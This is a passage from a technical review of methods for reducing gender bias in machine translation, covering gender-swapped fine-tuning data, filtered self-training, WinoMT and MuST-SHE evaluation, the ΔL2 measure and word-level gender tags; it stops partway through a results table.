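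Fine-tuning on the swapped sentences raised accuracy by 16 to 21 points and lowered BLEU by only about 0.1 points. The swapped sentences did slightly better than the handcrafted set in Spanish and Italian, but clearly worse in French. Combining all the data gave the highest accuracy in Spanish and Italian, 23.0 and 19.0 points above the baseline. In French, the combined data raised accuracy by 21.6 points. Only the handcrafted set alone did better there, but it lowered BLEU by about one point.

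Unlike the biographies, the swapped sentences also improved translations about people whose jobs contradict the stereotype. Accuracy on these anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 52.0% to 75.4% in Spanish, from 41.4% to 64.0% in French and from 34.9% to 56.6% in Italian. In the biography experiment, it had risen only from 44.3% to 44.5% by the end of fine-tuning. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect this result from data in which every profession occurs equally often with women and men. The stereotype gap (ΔS) did not close. In Spanish, it fell only from 17.9 to 16.9, because accuracy rose almost as much on the pro-stereotypical sentences, whereas the handcrafted set reduced it to 12.0. In Italian, the gap was smaller after fine-tuning on the swapped sentences (8.2) than on the handcrafted ones (14.0).

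Some of the gain may come from vocabulary that the training data shares with the test set. Naik and colleagues took their professions from the handcrafted set, and 86 of its 194 professions also occur in WinoMT. Saunders and Byrne ran a control without the shared professions, but Naik and colleagues did not.

### Adding ordinary sentences to prevent forgetting

Adding the random sample takes less data than any other known protection against the forgetting that the handcrafted set causes. A few hundred ordinary sentences recovered about four fifths of the lost BLEU in Spanish, almost two thirds in French and all of it in Italian. They help because the training loss then also penalises errors on general text. Mixed fine-tuning on the biographies worked the same way but used at least 100,000 ordinary sentences.

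Naik and colleagues conclude that the random sample is an attractive alternative to Elastic Weight Consolidation and lattice rescoring, which are harder to set up. The random sample changes neither the training loss nor the way the model translates. However, they ran neither of the other methods on their own models, so the comparison rests on results from different systems. Accuracy also fell with the random sample, by about one point in Spanish and Italian but by 6.0 points in French.

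The swapped set alone had hardly lowered BLEU, and adding random sentences to it brought little benefit. In French, BLEU fell slightly and accuracy rose by 2.8 points, the opposite of what the random sentences should do. Naik and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

### How faulty swaps turned "she" into "il"

The French models fine-tuned on swapped sentences made an error that the baseline had not made. They often translated "she" as *il*, "he". One test sentence was "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car". The baseline made both people masculine but translated the pronoun correctly:

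*Le coiffeur a crié au conducteur parce qu'elle a écrasé la voiture.*

The model fine-tuned on all the data made the driver feminine, and the hairdresser too, but got the pronoun wrong:

*La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'il a percuté la voiture.*

WinoMT counts the second translation as correct because the test doesn't check the pronoun. The French accuracies therefore include an unknown number of sentences in which the model corrected the noun but introduced an error in the pronoun. Naik and colleagues also found this error in translations of ordinary test texts. Models fine-tuned without the swapped sentences did not make it.

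They traced the error to two kinds of faulty pairs in the swapped data. In the first example, the pronoun and the profession refer to different people:

| | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| English | He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling. | She didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling. |
| French | Il n'a pas attendu que le journaliste l'appelle. | Il n'a pas attendu que la journaliste l'appelle. |

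The English program changed the gender of the person who didn't wait, and the French program changed the gender of the reporter. Each new sentence is grammatical, but training on the pair teaches the model that "she" means *il*. Naik and colleagues had required one pronoun and one profession in each English sentence, but they had not checked that the two referred to the same person.

In the other example, the noun and pronoun do refer to the same person. In the English sentence "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing", the program correctly changed "he" to "she". In French, it wrote *Si la cliente n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien*, with a feminine client and a masculine pronoun. Zmigrod and colleagues had described this weakness. In the dependency tree, *cliente* and *il* are connected only through the verbs *aime* and *paie*, which have no gender, so the program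 probably could not carry the change from the noun to the pronoun.

The reverse error, "he" translated as *elle*, did not appear. The selected sentences contained "he" about three times as often as "she", so faulty swaps mostly paired "she" with *il*. The Spanish and Italian models did not show the error, probably because both languages usually omit the subject pronoun. Omitting it leaves fewer faulty pairs in the training data and lets a model translate without choosing a pronoun.

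Naik and colleagues suggest using a coreference program to filter out the faulty pairs. That would remove the pair with the mismatched reporter, and in principle it could also find the missed pronoun in the sentence about the client. But the filter would have to solve the same problem that the translation model is supposed to learn to solve from the data.

### Adapting the model or debiasing its data

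In 2021, before these results, Tomalin and colleagues argued that researchers should stop trying to remove gender bias from translation data and adapt the finished model instead. They were responding to guidelines in which a European Union expert group asks developers to deal with bias in a dataset before training on it. They consider this advice impractical for translation, because one person spending five seconds on each of the 34.5 million sentences in their English-German data would need five and a half years without a break.

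They therefore tested three automatic ways of balancing the data and trained a new German model from scratch on each result:

| Training data | BLEU | Accuracy | Masculine to feminine translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Unbalanced sentences deleted | 38.2 | 47.9 | 7.1 to 1 |
| Sentences duplicated until balanced | 40.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 to 1 |
| Swapped sentences added | 41.1 | 59.1 | 3.4 to 1 |

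Deleting sentences did the most damage. Tomalin and colleagues kept a sentence only if its English side had as many male words as female ones, but much of the imbalance isn't visible in English. "Engineers say" has no gendered word, but its usual German translation, *Ingenieure sagen*, is masculine. The filter kept such sentences and removed many of the rare feminine forms. Duplicating sentences raised accuracy by 1.9 points but also raised ΔS from 13.4 to 17.5, probably because the repeated sentences about women were often stereotypical. For the swapped sentences, they followed Saunders and Byrne and had the biased model translate them.

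By comparison, fine-tuning the original model on the handcrafted set raised accuracy to 78.3%. This is clearly the better result, but the two methods differ both in when they introduce the new data and in the quality of that data.

Saunders and Byrne's results help to separate the effect of adapting a finished model from the effect of the data. When they fine-tuned the German model on original and swapped sentences, accuracy reached 64.0%, about five points more than Tomalin and colleagues got by training from scratch with similar data. BLEU was also higher, at 42.5 against 41.1, so adaptation has an advantage of its own. But the gain from 64.0% to 78.3% is much larger, and it must come from the data because both of those models were adapted.

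The 2023 results confirm this. Swapped sentences worked as well as handcrafted ones in two of three languages when they were paired with correctly edited translations instead of the biased model's output. Tomalin and colleagues were right that it makes sense to adapt a model with a few hundred trusted examples, and Naik and colleagues did that. But Tomalin and colleagues' conclusion that counterfactual data don't help holds only for the crude swaps they tested. Naik and colleagues did not show that a program can debias a whole corpus, since they used at most about a thousand short sentences from corpora of 35 to 135 million pairs. Their method also requires access to the original training data, which adaptation with the handcrafted set does not.

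Tomalin and colleagues also consider an objection to balancing the data. If most engineers in a society are men, data that reflect this may be accurate, and balancing them would introduce a bias. They reply that language technology influences how people speak and should be less biased than its sources, but they admit there is little evidence that less biased technology would make people less sexist. The objection has little force for gender coreference errors, because when a sentence calls the engineer "she", a masculine translation is wrong no matter how many engineers are men.

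### Swapping with newer models

Since 2024, researchers have used larger models to make the swaps. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, wanted a system that offers both forms when the English leaves a person's gender open. To train it, they needed all-masculine and all-feminine versions of existing human translations, and they compared two ways of producing them. In the first, they fine-tuned M2M, a translation model with 1.2 billion parameters, on English sentences with a gender tag after each person whose gender was open. The model then chose among the gender variants of the human translation, as in lattice rescoring. In the second, the language model GPT-3.5 edited the human translation after seeing six examples. Both methods kept the other words of the human translation, so the model's masculine default could do less harm than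 in forward translation.

M2M and GPT-3.5 performed about equally well in most languages, but in Russian GPT-3.5 produced alternatives for only 58% of the sentences that needed them, against 89% for M2M. Garg and colleagues also compared M2M with GATE, an earlier rewriting program. When the two systems turned masculine French translations into feminine ones, M2M's recall was 72.5% and GATE's was 27%, with almost the same precision (89.3% and 91%).

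Garg and colleagues then ran an entire training corpus through the M2M version and trained a new model on the result. The new model's BLEU score on general text was unchanged in German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points in French, Portuguese, Russian and Italian, whereas Tomalin and colleagues had lost between 1.6 and 4.5 points. Altering a whole corpus is therefore less harmful than it seemed in 2021, at least if the program edits human translations. The new model also scored almost equally well against masculine and feminine references, but mainly because it gave both forms. Garg and colleagues did not measure how often it gets a person's gender wrong when a pronoun makes the gender clear.

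In *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025) used language models and human checks to swap the gender in Ukrainian sentences about people with job titles. They then fine-tuned the open model Aya-101 to do the swapping. They used the balanced data to train a program that recognises names and similar expressions in text, not a translation model.

The largest experiment concerns speech. Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems*, worked with a Microsoft model that translates English audio directly into Spanish or Italian text. "I am a teacher" becomes *Soy profesor* or *Soy profesora* depending on the speaker's gender. The training translations came from a text translation system, which did not have the audio and mostly used the masculine. Bansal and colleagues took 2 million recordings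 containing "I", "my" or a similar pronoun, half from women and half from men, and had GPT-4 rewrite the translations to match the speaker's gender. They gave GPT-4 ten examples and had it write out its reasoning. Without the reasoning, it sometimes also changed the gender of other people in the sentence, much like the faulty swaps in French.

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of these sentences and ordinary ones that contained no first-person pronoun. The ordinary sentences made up 20% of the mixture. BLEU declined when their share was lower, which supports mixing in ordinary text. For female speakers, the share of gendered words with the correct form rose from 10.1% to 87.1% in Spanish and from 8.8% to 84.7% in Italian. For male speakers, it fell by less than two points. They also trained the model to predict the speaker's gender from the audio, but this helped mainly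 when the share of ordinary sentences was higher.

Bansal and colleagues tested on MuST-SHE, which also contains sentences whose English words indicate a person's gender, such as "She is a doctor". On these, they report a much smaller gain, from 80.5% to 82.1% in Spanish and from 77.1% to 80.2% in Italian. GPT-4 had changed only the words that referred to the speaker, so most of the new training signal linked gender to the voice, and very little linked a noun to a pronoun.

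## Training on the model's own filtered translations

When Saunders and Byrne had their model translate gender-swapped sentences to create new training data, the data repeated the model's errors. In 2021, Choubey and colleagues also trained a model on its own translations, but they discarded every translation that contained a word of the wrong gender. Their method, gender-filtered self-training, raised average accuracy on WinoMT across five languages from 52.4% to 58.8% and left BLEU almost unchanged. The gains ranged from 11.2 points in Italian to 1.1 in Hebrew. In Russian, automatic scoring showed a gain of 4.9 points, but a human judge found no improvement.

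### From English news to training pairs

The method needs a finished translation model and a large amount of English text, but no new human translations:

1. A program searches English news for sentences with only one gender. A feminine sentence must have at least one feminine pronoun, no masculine pronoun and no masculine word from a list of 104 pairs such as "brother" and "sister". The rule for masculine sentences is the reverse.
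2. The existing model translates these sentences.
3. A morphological analyser reads the gender of the words in each translation. A feminine sentence stays only if its translation has at least one grammatically feminine word and no masculine one. Neuter words, which exist in German and Russian, don't matter.
4. The program cuts the larger of the two sets down to the size of the smaller.
5. The researchers add both sets to the original training data and train a new model from scratch.

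One sentence that passed the first step began "Another passenger was held for three days for using her phone". The German model translated "another passenger" as the masculine *ein weiterer Passagier* and "her phone" as *sein Telefon* ("his phone"). Without a filter, this pair would train the new model to translate "her" as "his". The analyser finds the masculine words, so the program drops the pair.

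Filtering allows a biased model to produce useful training data. Suppose a model uses the correct gender in only 40% of its translations of sentences about women. Without the filter, 60% of these translations would be training examples with the wrong gender. With the filter, nearly all the remaining examples have the right gender, even though the model that produced them has not improved.

The filter is crude, because it treats words for things like words for people. It dropped a correct translation of "She had her share of sorrows that money could not comfort" because *Anteil*, "share", is masculine. As a result, few sentences survive:

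| From English into | Original training pairs | Feminine English sentences | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.2 million | 1.8 million | 428,000 (23.8%) |
| French | 35.7 million | 4.2 million | 150,000 (3.6%) |
| Hebrew | 180,000 | 1.8 million | 29,000 (1.6%) |
| Italian | 161,000 | 1.8 million | 81,000 (4.5%) |
| Russian | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 184,000 (10.2%) |

The filter probably kept more German and Russian sentences because neuter nouns pass it. In French, Italian and Hebrew, every noun is masculine or feminine, so most sentences longer than a few words contain a noun of the gender the filter rejects.

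The filter keeps a feminine sentence only if its translation contains no masculine nouns, so none of the new sentences mention both a woman and a man. As with the handcrafted set, a model can fit them all by translating everyone as feminine whenever "she" or "her" appears.

### What the filter contributes

Choubey and colleagues checked the filter by hand on a sample of 100 German translations. Among the feminine sentences, 8% had a gender error. The filter removed all of these, but also another 86% that were fine. It kept at most ten sentences of the sample, so this is weak evidence of its reliability.

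A better test used the same number of feminine and masculine English sentences but did not filter the translations. German accuracy rose from 75.5% to only 78.7%, compared with 85.4% for the full method. A control that used random English sentences also reached 78.7%. Balancing the English sentences by gender therefore gave no improvement by itself, and the full method's advantage over random sentences came entirely from discarding translations.

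Choubey and colleagues suggest that even a small share of gender errors can limit a model's performance. The filter removes errors, but it also guarantees that every feminine sentence contains a feminine word and no masculine one, so each sentence trains the model more strongly toward feminine forms than an ordinary correct translation would. Their experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Results in five languages

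Each cell shows accuracy on WinoMT, then ΔR, the gap in recall between men and women.

| From English into | Baseline | Random self-training | Filtered, retrained | Filtered, fine-tuned | Feminine sentences only | Masculine sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5 / 18.8 | 78.7 / 13.0 | 85.4 / −0.3 | 83.2 / 3.5 | 84.0 / −1.0 | 75.5 / 22.0 |
| French | 66.2 / 13.3 | 65.0 / 15.0 | 71.0 / 10.2 | 72.2 / 4.8 | 69.3 / 5.6 | 64.8 / 25.0 |
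| Hebrew | 47.5 / 30.9 | 46.9 / 31.9 | 48.6 / 31.6 | 47.2 / 31.3 | 48.2 / 25.1 | 48.8 / 34.7 |
| Italian | 38.8 / 50.9 | 39.4 / 55.9 | 50.0 / 41.3 | 40.9 / 51.8 | 48.0 / 24.6 | 40.1 / 65.0 |
| Russian | 34.1 / 46.6 | 33.3 / 45.0 | 39.0 / 47.8 | 36.1 / 47.6 | 37.1 / 43.0 | 34.8 / 50.9 |
| Average accuracy | 52.4 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 52.8 |

The retrained German model's accuracy matches the 85.3% that Saunders and Byrne reached by training to convergence on the handcrafted set. If none of the neutral sentences counted as correct, it got the gender right for about 91% of both men and women. Its BLEU score went from 41.7 to 41.8, whereas their model lost 6.2 points. It also needed a smaller improvement in accuracy, since theirs started at 60.1%.

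In the other languages, BLEU changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Professional translators also rated 300 WinoMT translations per language on a six-point scale. The retrained models were rated significantly better than the baselines in German, Hebrew and Italian, but did not differ significantly from them in French or Russian.

Hebrew accuracy barely changed. The Hebrew model started from little data, and the filter left it only 29,000 feminine sentences. Yet the handcrafted set raised accuracy by 14.4 points in a Hebrew model with a similarly small training set. The handcrafted sentences contained feminine job titles that the model might never have produced itself, and self-training can't add titles the model doesn't produce.

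The stereotype gap, ΔS, changed less than accuracy did. It fell from 16.9 to 9.3 in French, but it rose slightly in German, from 4.1 to 4.5, and fell by less than four points in the other languages.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

Retraining on millions of sentences takes a lot of computation, so Choubey and colleagues also fine-tuned the existing models on the filtered sentences. They mixed in an equal number of original training sentences to prevent forgetting, as in the mixed fine-tuning of Chu and colleagues.

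On average, fine-tuning achieved a little over half the gain of retraining. It nearly matched retraining in German and did better in French, with a ΔR of 4.8 against 10.2 for retraining. In Italian it gained only 2.1 points, compared with 11.2 for retraining. In Hebrew accuracy fell from 47.5% to 47.2%, although Choubey and colleagues write that fine-tuning consistently improves on the baseline. BLEU stayed about the same except in Russian, where it dropped by 1.1 points.

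Fine-tuning therefore worked well for the two models that started with the most training data and the highest accuracy. It had little effect on the weaker models, though it required few resources.

### Women only, men only, and starting from German

Nearly all the benefit came from the feminine sentences. Adding only these raised average accuracy to 57.3%, while adding only the masculine ones left it almost unchanged at 52.8%. The feminine sentences alone also gave a smaller recall gap than the balanced set in four languages, and in German the gap was close to zero with either set. A balanced supplement is therefore not the best way to balance a model, because adding both genders equally can't cancel an imbalance already in the original data.

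Even the feminine-only supplement didn't remove the masculine default. With it, the Italian training data had at least twice as many feminine-only sentences as masculine-only ones, but the model's recall was still 24.6 points higher for men. Over 93% of the original Italian pairs fall into neither group, and many of these probably use masculine nouns for people whose gender the English doesn't specify, as Tomalin and colleagues observed with "engineers" in German.

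For German, Choubey and colleagues also tried the method in the opposite direction, known as back-translation. They selected German news sentences with words of only one gender and at least one gendered pronoun, translated them with a German-English model, and kept the pairs whose English also had only one gender. Accuracy reached 87.7%, the highest in the study. The new model learns to produce the German side of each pair, which in this case people had written, so translation errors end up on the English side, where they do less damage.

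This version needs much more text, though, since 90 million German sentences yielded only as many filtered pairs as 26 million English ones. It also needs separate text for each target language, whereas the same English sentences work for all of them.

### What human judges found

Fluent speakers of German, Italian and Russian judged 100 translations from each model, half about women and half about men. They labelled the person in each translation as masculine, feminine, inconsistent (some words masculine, others feminine), ambiguous (valid for either gender) or missing. Ambiguous translations counted as correct, and inconsistent translations and those missing the person counted as wrong.

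The sample left out the neutral sentences. To make the automatic scores comparable, the table leaves them out too, on the assumption that none of them counted as correct.

| | Baseline, human | Baseline, automatic | Filtered, human | Filtered, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 79% | 80% | 93% | 91% |
| Italian | 50% | 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Russian | 80% | 36% | 79% | 42% |

In German, the human and automatic evaluations agree closely. In Italian, the judge was more lenient than the program, partly because the program can't recognise ambiguous translations and marked 67% of those from the retrained model as wrong. Both evaluations still show a clear improvement of similar size.

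The judges also found fewer inconsistent translations after self-training, 8.5% on average against 12.8%. This matters because Naik and colleagues' swapped sentences had corrected French nouns but introduced pronoun errors.

### The Russian discrepancy

The Russian judge accepted 80% of the baseline's translations, 44 points more than the automatic figure. Chance could explain a difference of about eight points in a sample of 100, but not one this large. Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the gap.

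Part of the gap between the automatic score and the judge's must come from words whose gender the program can't identify and therefore counts as errors. These made up about 13% of the Russian translations that Kocmi and colleagues scored. For the Russian baseline here, the published accuracy, ΔR and F1 scores together imply about 24%. They also imply that the program marked the model correct for only about 60% of the men, which would be strange for a model strongly biased toward masculine forms. But even counting every unidentified case as correct would raise the automatic score only from 36% to about 60%.

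Russian job titles probably explain much of the rest. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* points out that Russians often call a female doctor *vrach*, a masculine noun, because the feminine *vrachikha* sounds rude. The verb can still show that she is a woman. When the researchers had OPUS-MT translate a sentence about a female courier many times, the noun was always the masculine *perevozchik*, but the verb "thanked" was sometimes the feminine *poblagodarila* and sometimes the masculine *poblagodaril*. WinoMT's program checks only the noun, so it counts both versions as errors, although a Russian reader may take the one with the feminine verb to be about a woman.

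This explanation works only if the judge accepted such sentences instead of calling them inconsistent. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021), the inconsistent translations all had the wrong gender on the noun and the right one on a pronoun. The program had also marked these wrong, so they don't contribute to the gap. Only one person judged the Russian translations, and a second might have been stricter. The two German judges agreed on just 78% of the baseline's translations.

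Other results also suggest that the program scores Russian too low. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020) gave their models the correct gender of each person along with the sentence. The German model scored 89.0%, but the Russian one only 55.9%. In 2025, OPUS-MT and another widely used model, M2M100, both scored about 48% in Russian on sentences where the gender was clear, roughly what a system would get by always using the masculine noun.

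Stanovsky and colleagues reported over 85% agreement between program and annotators in every language, including Russian. But their annotators marked the gender of a highlighted person, such as *el doctor*, much as the program does. Someone looking at *vrach* this way may well answer "masculine" even if the verb is feminine.

A low Russian score on WinoMT therefore doesn't show how often a reader would see the wrong gender, and a small gain may not be an improvement. Filtered self-training is especially prone to this problem because Choubey and colleagues filtered the Russian translations with the same analyser that WinoMT uses to score them. The filter drops a correct sentence about a female *vrach* because the noun is masculine, and keeps sentences with feminine nouns. That could have taught the model to write nouns that the scorer marks as correct, which would raise the automatic score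 without changing the judge's verdict.

### Sentences from TED talks

WinoMT's sentences are artificial, so Choubey and colleagues also tested the French and Italian models on MuST-SHE. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, which is built from transcripts and translations of TED talks and has just over 1,000 passages for each language. In about half of them, only the speaker's voice indicates the gender, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". The rest contain a word that indicates it, such as a pronoun, a name or a noun like "mom". Choubey and colleagues used only this second group, which has 502 passages in Italian and 462 in French.

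Each passage has a correct translation and a copy of that translation with the gender reversed. One passage calls the inventor Dean Kamen "one of the great DIY innovators". The correct Italian has *uno dei* and *innovatori*, and the reversed copy has *una delle* and *innovatrici*. Accuracy is the share of gendered words in the correct version that also appear in the system's translation. A system that chooses a different word for "innovators" loses points even if the gender is right.

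*Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a measure that avoids this problem. It counts only the gendered words that the system translated with the expected word in either gender:

gender accuracy = correct forms / (correct forms + reversed forms)

The scores that Choubey and colleagues published are enough to calculate it. All figures are percentages, before and after self-training.

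| | Correct form | Reversed form | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, feminine | 32.5 → 41.9 | 30.0 → 20.0 | 52 → 68 |
| Italian, masculine | 58.8 → 61.6 | 10.0 → 7.3 | 85 → 89 |
| French, feminine | 57.5 → 60.9 | 11.5 → 8.1 | 83 → 88 |
| French, masculine | 68.0 → 66.8 | 7.3 → 7.1 | 90 → 90 |

On the original measure, the French score for men fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. But the reversed forms didn't increase, so the model wasn't translating more men as women. Its output matched slightly fewer of the expected words in either gender, and the difference is only about five words.

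The Italian model improved most for women, as it did on WinoMT, though it was still less accurate for women than for men. The French model had less room to improve because the baseline already chose the right gender for 83% of the feminine words it matched. The improvement therefore extends beyond sentences built like WinoMT's, but its size depends heavily on how weak the model was at the start.

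### Forms the model never produces

The method can only select from translations the model produces. If a German model always translates "engineer" as *Ingenieur*, the filter drops every sentence about a female engineer, and the new model gets no additional examples of *Ingenieurin*. The new model may still generalise from the sentences in which the original got the gender right, as the smaller stereotype gap in French suggests, but it needs enough of them. Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that the original model must get at least some feminine cases right. Self-training later gave only a weak result in a multilingual model.

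Sampling several translations of each sentence might help, though Choubey and colleagues did not try it. If a model gives the feminine form a probability of 10%, its most probable translation will normally be masculine. But 20 random samples would include at least one feminine translation 88% of the time, and the filter could select it.

*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested the sampling without a gender filter. Models trained on several of a larger model's translations of each sentence showed less gender bias than models trained on only one. This is weak support because the target languages were Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, which don't divide nouns into masculine and feminine.

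The filter also needs a morphological analyser for the target language, and many smaller languages have no reliable one. Analysers that recognise only masculine, feminine and neuter can't be used to select non-binary forms. As an alternative, Choubey and colleagues suggest filtering the data by translating each output back into English, but they leave this for later work.

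## Testing the second person in the sentence, and word-level gender tags

WinoMT scores only one of the two people in each sentence, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model links the pronoun to the right person. In 2020, Saunders and colleagues scored the other person too and found that, after fine-tuning on the handcrafted set, their models mostly gave the pronoun's gender to both people. Fine-tuning on sentences about a woman and a man, each marked with a gender tag, almost eliminated this effect. But these models beat the original ones only when another source supplied the tag for each new sentence.

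### What ΔL2 measures

WinoMT opens with "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." According to the test's labels, "she" is the developer, which makes the developer the primary entity. The sentence doesn't indicate the designer's gender. A Spanish translation can combine the two nouns in four ways:

| Developer | Designer | Counts towards accuracy | Counts towards L2 |
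|---|---|---|---|
| *la desarrolladora* | *el diseñador* | yes | no |
| *la desarrolladora* | *la diseñadora* | yes | yes |
| *el desarrollador* | *el diseñador* | no | no |
| *el desarrollador* | *la diseñadora* | no | yes |

L2 is the share of sentences in which the secondary entity has the gender that belongs to the primary entity. ΔL2 is the change in that share after fine-tuning:

L2 = sentences whose secondary entity has the primary entity's gender / all sentences

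ΔL2 = L2(fine-tuned model) − L2(original model)

*La diseñadora* can be a correct translation, since the designer may be a woman, but the designer's gender should not depend on the developer's pronoun. Garg and colleagues' 2024 system would offer both the masculine and feminine forms here, because it treats each person whose gender is open as a separate choice.

ΔL2 detects this dependence because WinoMT has almost equal numbers of sentences with "he" and "she". Suppose the original model always outputs *el diseñador*. This form matches the pronoun in the sentence with "he" but not in the one with "she", so L2 is 50% for the pair. If fine-tuning makes the model always output *la diseñadora*, L2 is still 50% and ΔL2 is 0. If the model instead switches from *el diseñador* to *la diseñadora* when "he" changes to "she", L2 is 100% and ΔL2 is 50%. A general increase in feminine forms therefore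 doesn't raise ΔL2.

### Both people take the pronoun's gender

Saunders and colleagues first measured ΔL2 for the models fine-tuned on the handcrafted set without WinoMT's professions. With rescoring, these models had raised accuracy by 22.2 points to 82.3% in German, and by 16.7 points to 66.3% in Spanish. ΔL2 was higher than the gain in accuracy, at 27.4 in German and 29.7 in Spanish. So the share of second people translated with the pronoun's gender grew by more than the share of first people, although the pronoun referred only to the first.

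The second person even matched the pronoun's gender more often than the first. In German, each matched it in more than 82% of the translations, so both must have matched it together in at least 64%.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the models learned to apply the pronoun's gender to the first noun. In the handcrafted sentences, the person always comes first. In WinoMT, the primary entity comes first in only about a third of the sentences, and the secondary entity comes first in the rest. A model that gave the pronoun's gender to the first noun and ignored the pronoun for the other would correctly translate the third of men and women who come first and, by chance, half of the rest, or about 67% in total. The Spanish model's accuracy of 66.3% is close to that. The German model's accuracy is too high for this rule alone, which fits the estimate that it usually changed both nouns.

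Naik and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023 with much stronger models. In their French example, where a hairdresser shouts at a driver because "she" crashed the car, the model that had learned from gender-swapped sentences made both people feminine. The model fine-tuned without those sentences, on the handcrafted set and a random sample of ordinary ones, did the same:

*La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'elle a écrasé la voiture.*

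Naik and colleagues concluded that the models may condition on any pronoun in the sentence instead of resolving the coreference. They write that this happened frequently in French, Spanish and Italian, but they give no counts.

### Four training sets with gender tags

Saunders and colleagues then tried to tell the model directly which noun to change. They added a tag, a token that appears only in the English text, right after the noun. In the test, they tagged only the primary entity, as in "The developer [F] argued with the designer because she did not like the design." For fine-tuning, they made four tagged versions of the handcrafted set:

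| Set | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | the trainer [F] finished her work | adds a tag to each profession |
| V2 | the trainer [F] finished the work | also removes the pronoun |
| V3 | the trainer [F] and the choreographer [M] finished the work | adds a second person with a different gender |
| V4 | the trainer [F], the choreographer [M] | reduces the sentence to the two people |

In V1 and V2, a model can still succeed by using one gender for the whole sentence. In V3, doing so gets one of the two professions wrong in every tagged sentence, so the model can lower its loss on both nouns only by matching each tag to the noun before it.

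Saunders and colleagues tested each model with correct tags from WinoMT's labels, with automatic tags, and with no tags. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ΔL2. All the results come from rescoring the original model's translations. BLEU never fell by more than 0.3 points.

| Fine-tuning set | German, correct tags | German, automatic | German, no tags | Spanish, correct tags | Spanish, automatic | Spanish, no tags |
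|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 60.1 / – | – | – | 49.6 / – |
| Handcrafted | – | – | 82.3 / 27.4 | – | – | 66.3 / 29.7 |
| V1 | 81.7 / 26.6 | 81.7 / 26.5 | 81.5 / 26.6 | 69.0 / 26.4 | 68.5 / 31.2 | 67.3 / 29.6 |
| V2 | 84.1 / 24.2 | 83.6 / 24.8 | 71.2 / 9.2 | 70.9 / 13.2 | 69.7 / 18.4 | 52.1 / 3.5 |
| V3 | 77.4 / 1.1 | 79.9 / 3.7 | 57.5 / −5.8 | 80.6 / 0.3 | 77.7 / 6.4 | 47.9 / −2.5 |
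| V4 | 80.6 / 2.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 60.5 / −2.0 | 83.1 / 8.7 | 80.6 / 12.6 | 48.5 / −0.6 |

The V1 models hardly used the tags, presumably because "his" or "her" already gave the answer in training. Their accuracy was almost the same with and without the tags. The V2 models did use the tags, but often applied them to the wrong person as well, even though each tag came directly after the right noun.

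With correct tags, V3 raised accuracy by 17.3 points in German and 31.0 in Spanish while leaving the second person almost unaffected. V4 reached higher accuracy in both languages, but in Spanish its ΔL2 was 8.7.

In German, V2 has the highest accuracy in the table, 6.7 points above V3. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would have preferred V2, even though it gave the pronoun's gender to the second person far more often than V3 did.

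### Where the tags come from

Without tags, the V3 models were slightly less accurate than the original ones, at 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish. This is unsurprising, because V3 contains no gendered pronouns, so the models learned to follow a tag but could not learn which person "she" refers to. Whoever or whatever writes the tags must therefore resolve the coreference. The 80.6% in Spanish was measured with correct tags, which already supply the gender, so it isn't a fair comparison with the 66.3% from the untagged handcrafted set.

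The automatic tags allow a fairer comparison. They come from RoBERTa, the language model that the same group later used to choose between gender variants. RoBERTa was used to pick the person the pronoun referred to, and the resulting tags matched WinoMT's labels in 84% of sentences. They matched equally well for men and women, and for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. With these tags, V3 was 11.4 points more accurate than the untagged set in Spanish but 2.4 points less accurate in German, and its ΔL2 was far lower in both languages.

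ΔL2 was higher with automatic tags than with correct ones, as expected. When RoBERTa picks the wrong person, the model follows the misplaced tag and gives the pronoun's gender to the secondary entity. It is less clear why V3's German accuracy was 2.5 points higher with automatic tags. Saunders and colleagues say automatic tags performed slightly worse overall and don't discuss this exception.

Separating the two tasks also lets the information in a tag come from outside the sentence. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, point out that "The nurse finished his work", one of the handcrafted sentences, could follow "The technician left early". In that case, "his" may refer to the technician, leaving the nurse's gender unspecified. A model that translates one sentence at a time can't detect this, but the user or a program that reads the whole document might.

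### Annotating every word from the start

Stafanovičs and colleagues also used word-level gender information in 2020, but they trained their models from scratch with it. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. A morphological analyser determined the grammatical gender of each word in the human translation.
2. The program fast_align matched these words with the English ones.
3. Each English word received the gender of its match: feminine, masculine, neuter or unknown.
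4. The researchers changed the annotations of randomly chosen words to "unknown" and added a second copy of the data with no gender information, so that the models would also work without it.

This method annotates words for things as well as people. For example, Latvian has two words for "injury", the feminine *trauma* and the masculine *ievainojums*, and the annotation helps the model predict the right one during training. The annotations were therefore useful in many sentences that didn't mention a person.

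For new sentences, a coreference program found the noun the pronoun referred to and annotated its gender, leaving every other word "unknown". Stafanovičs and colleagues tried two such programs. The table compares the results from the better one, AllenNLP, with the results from using the correct gender in WinoMT's labels. Each cell gives accuracy, then the stereotype gap ΔS.

| From English into | Baseline | Correct gender | AllenNLP |
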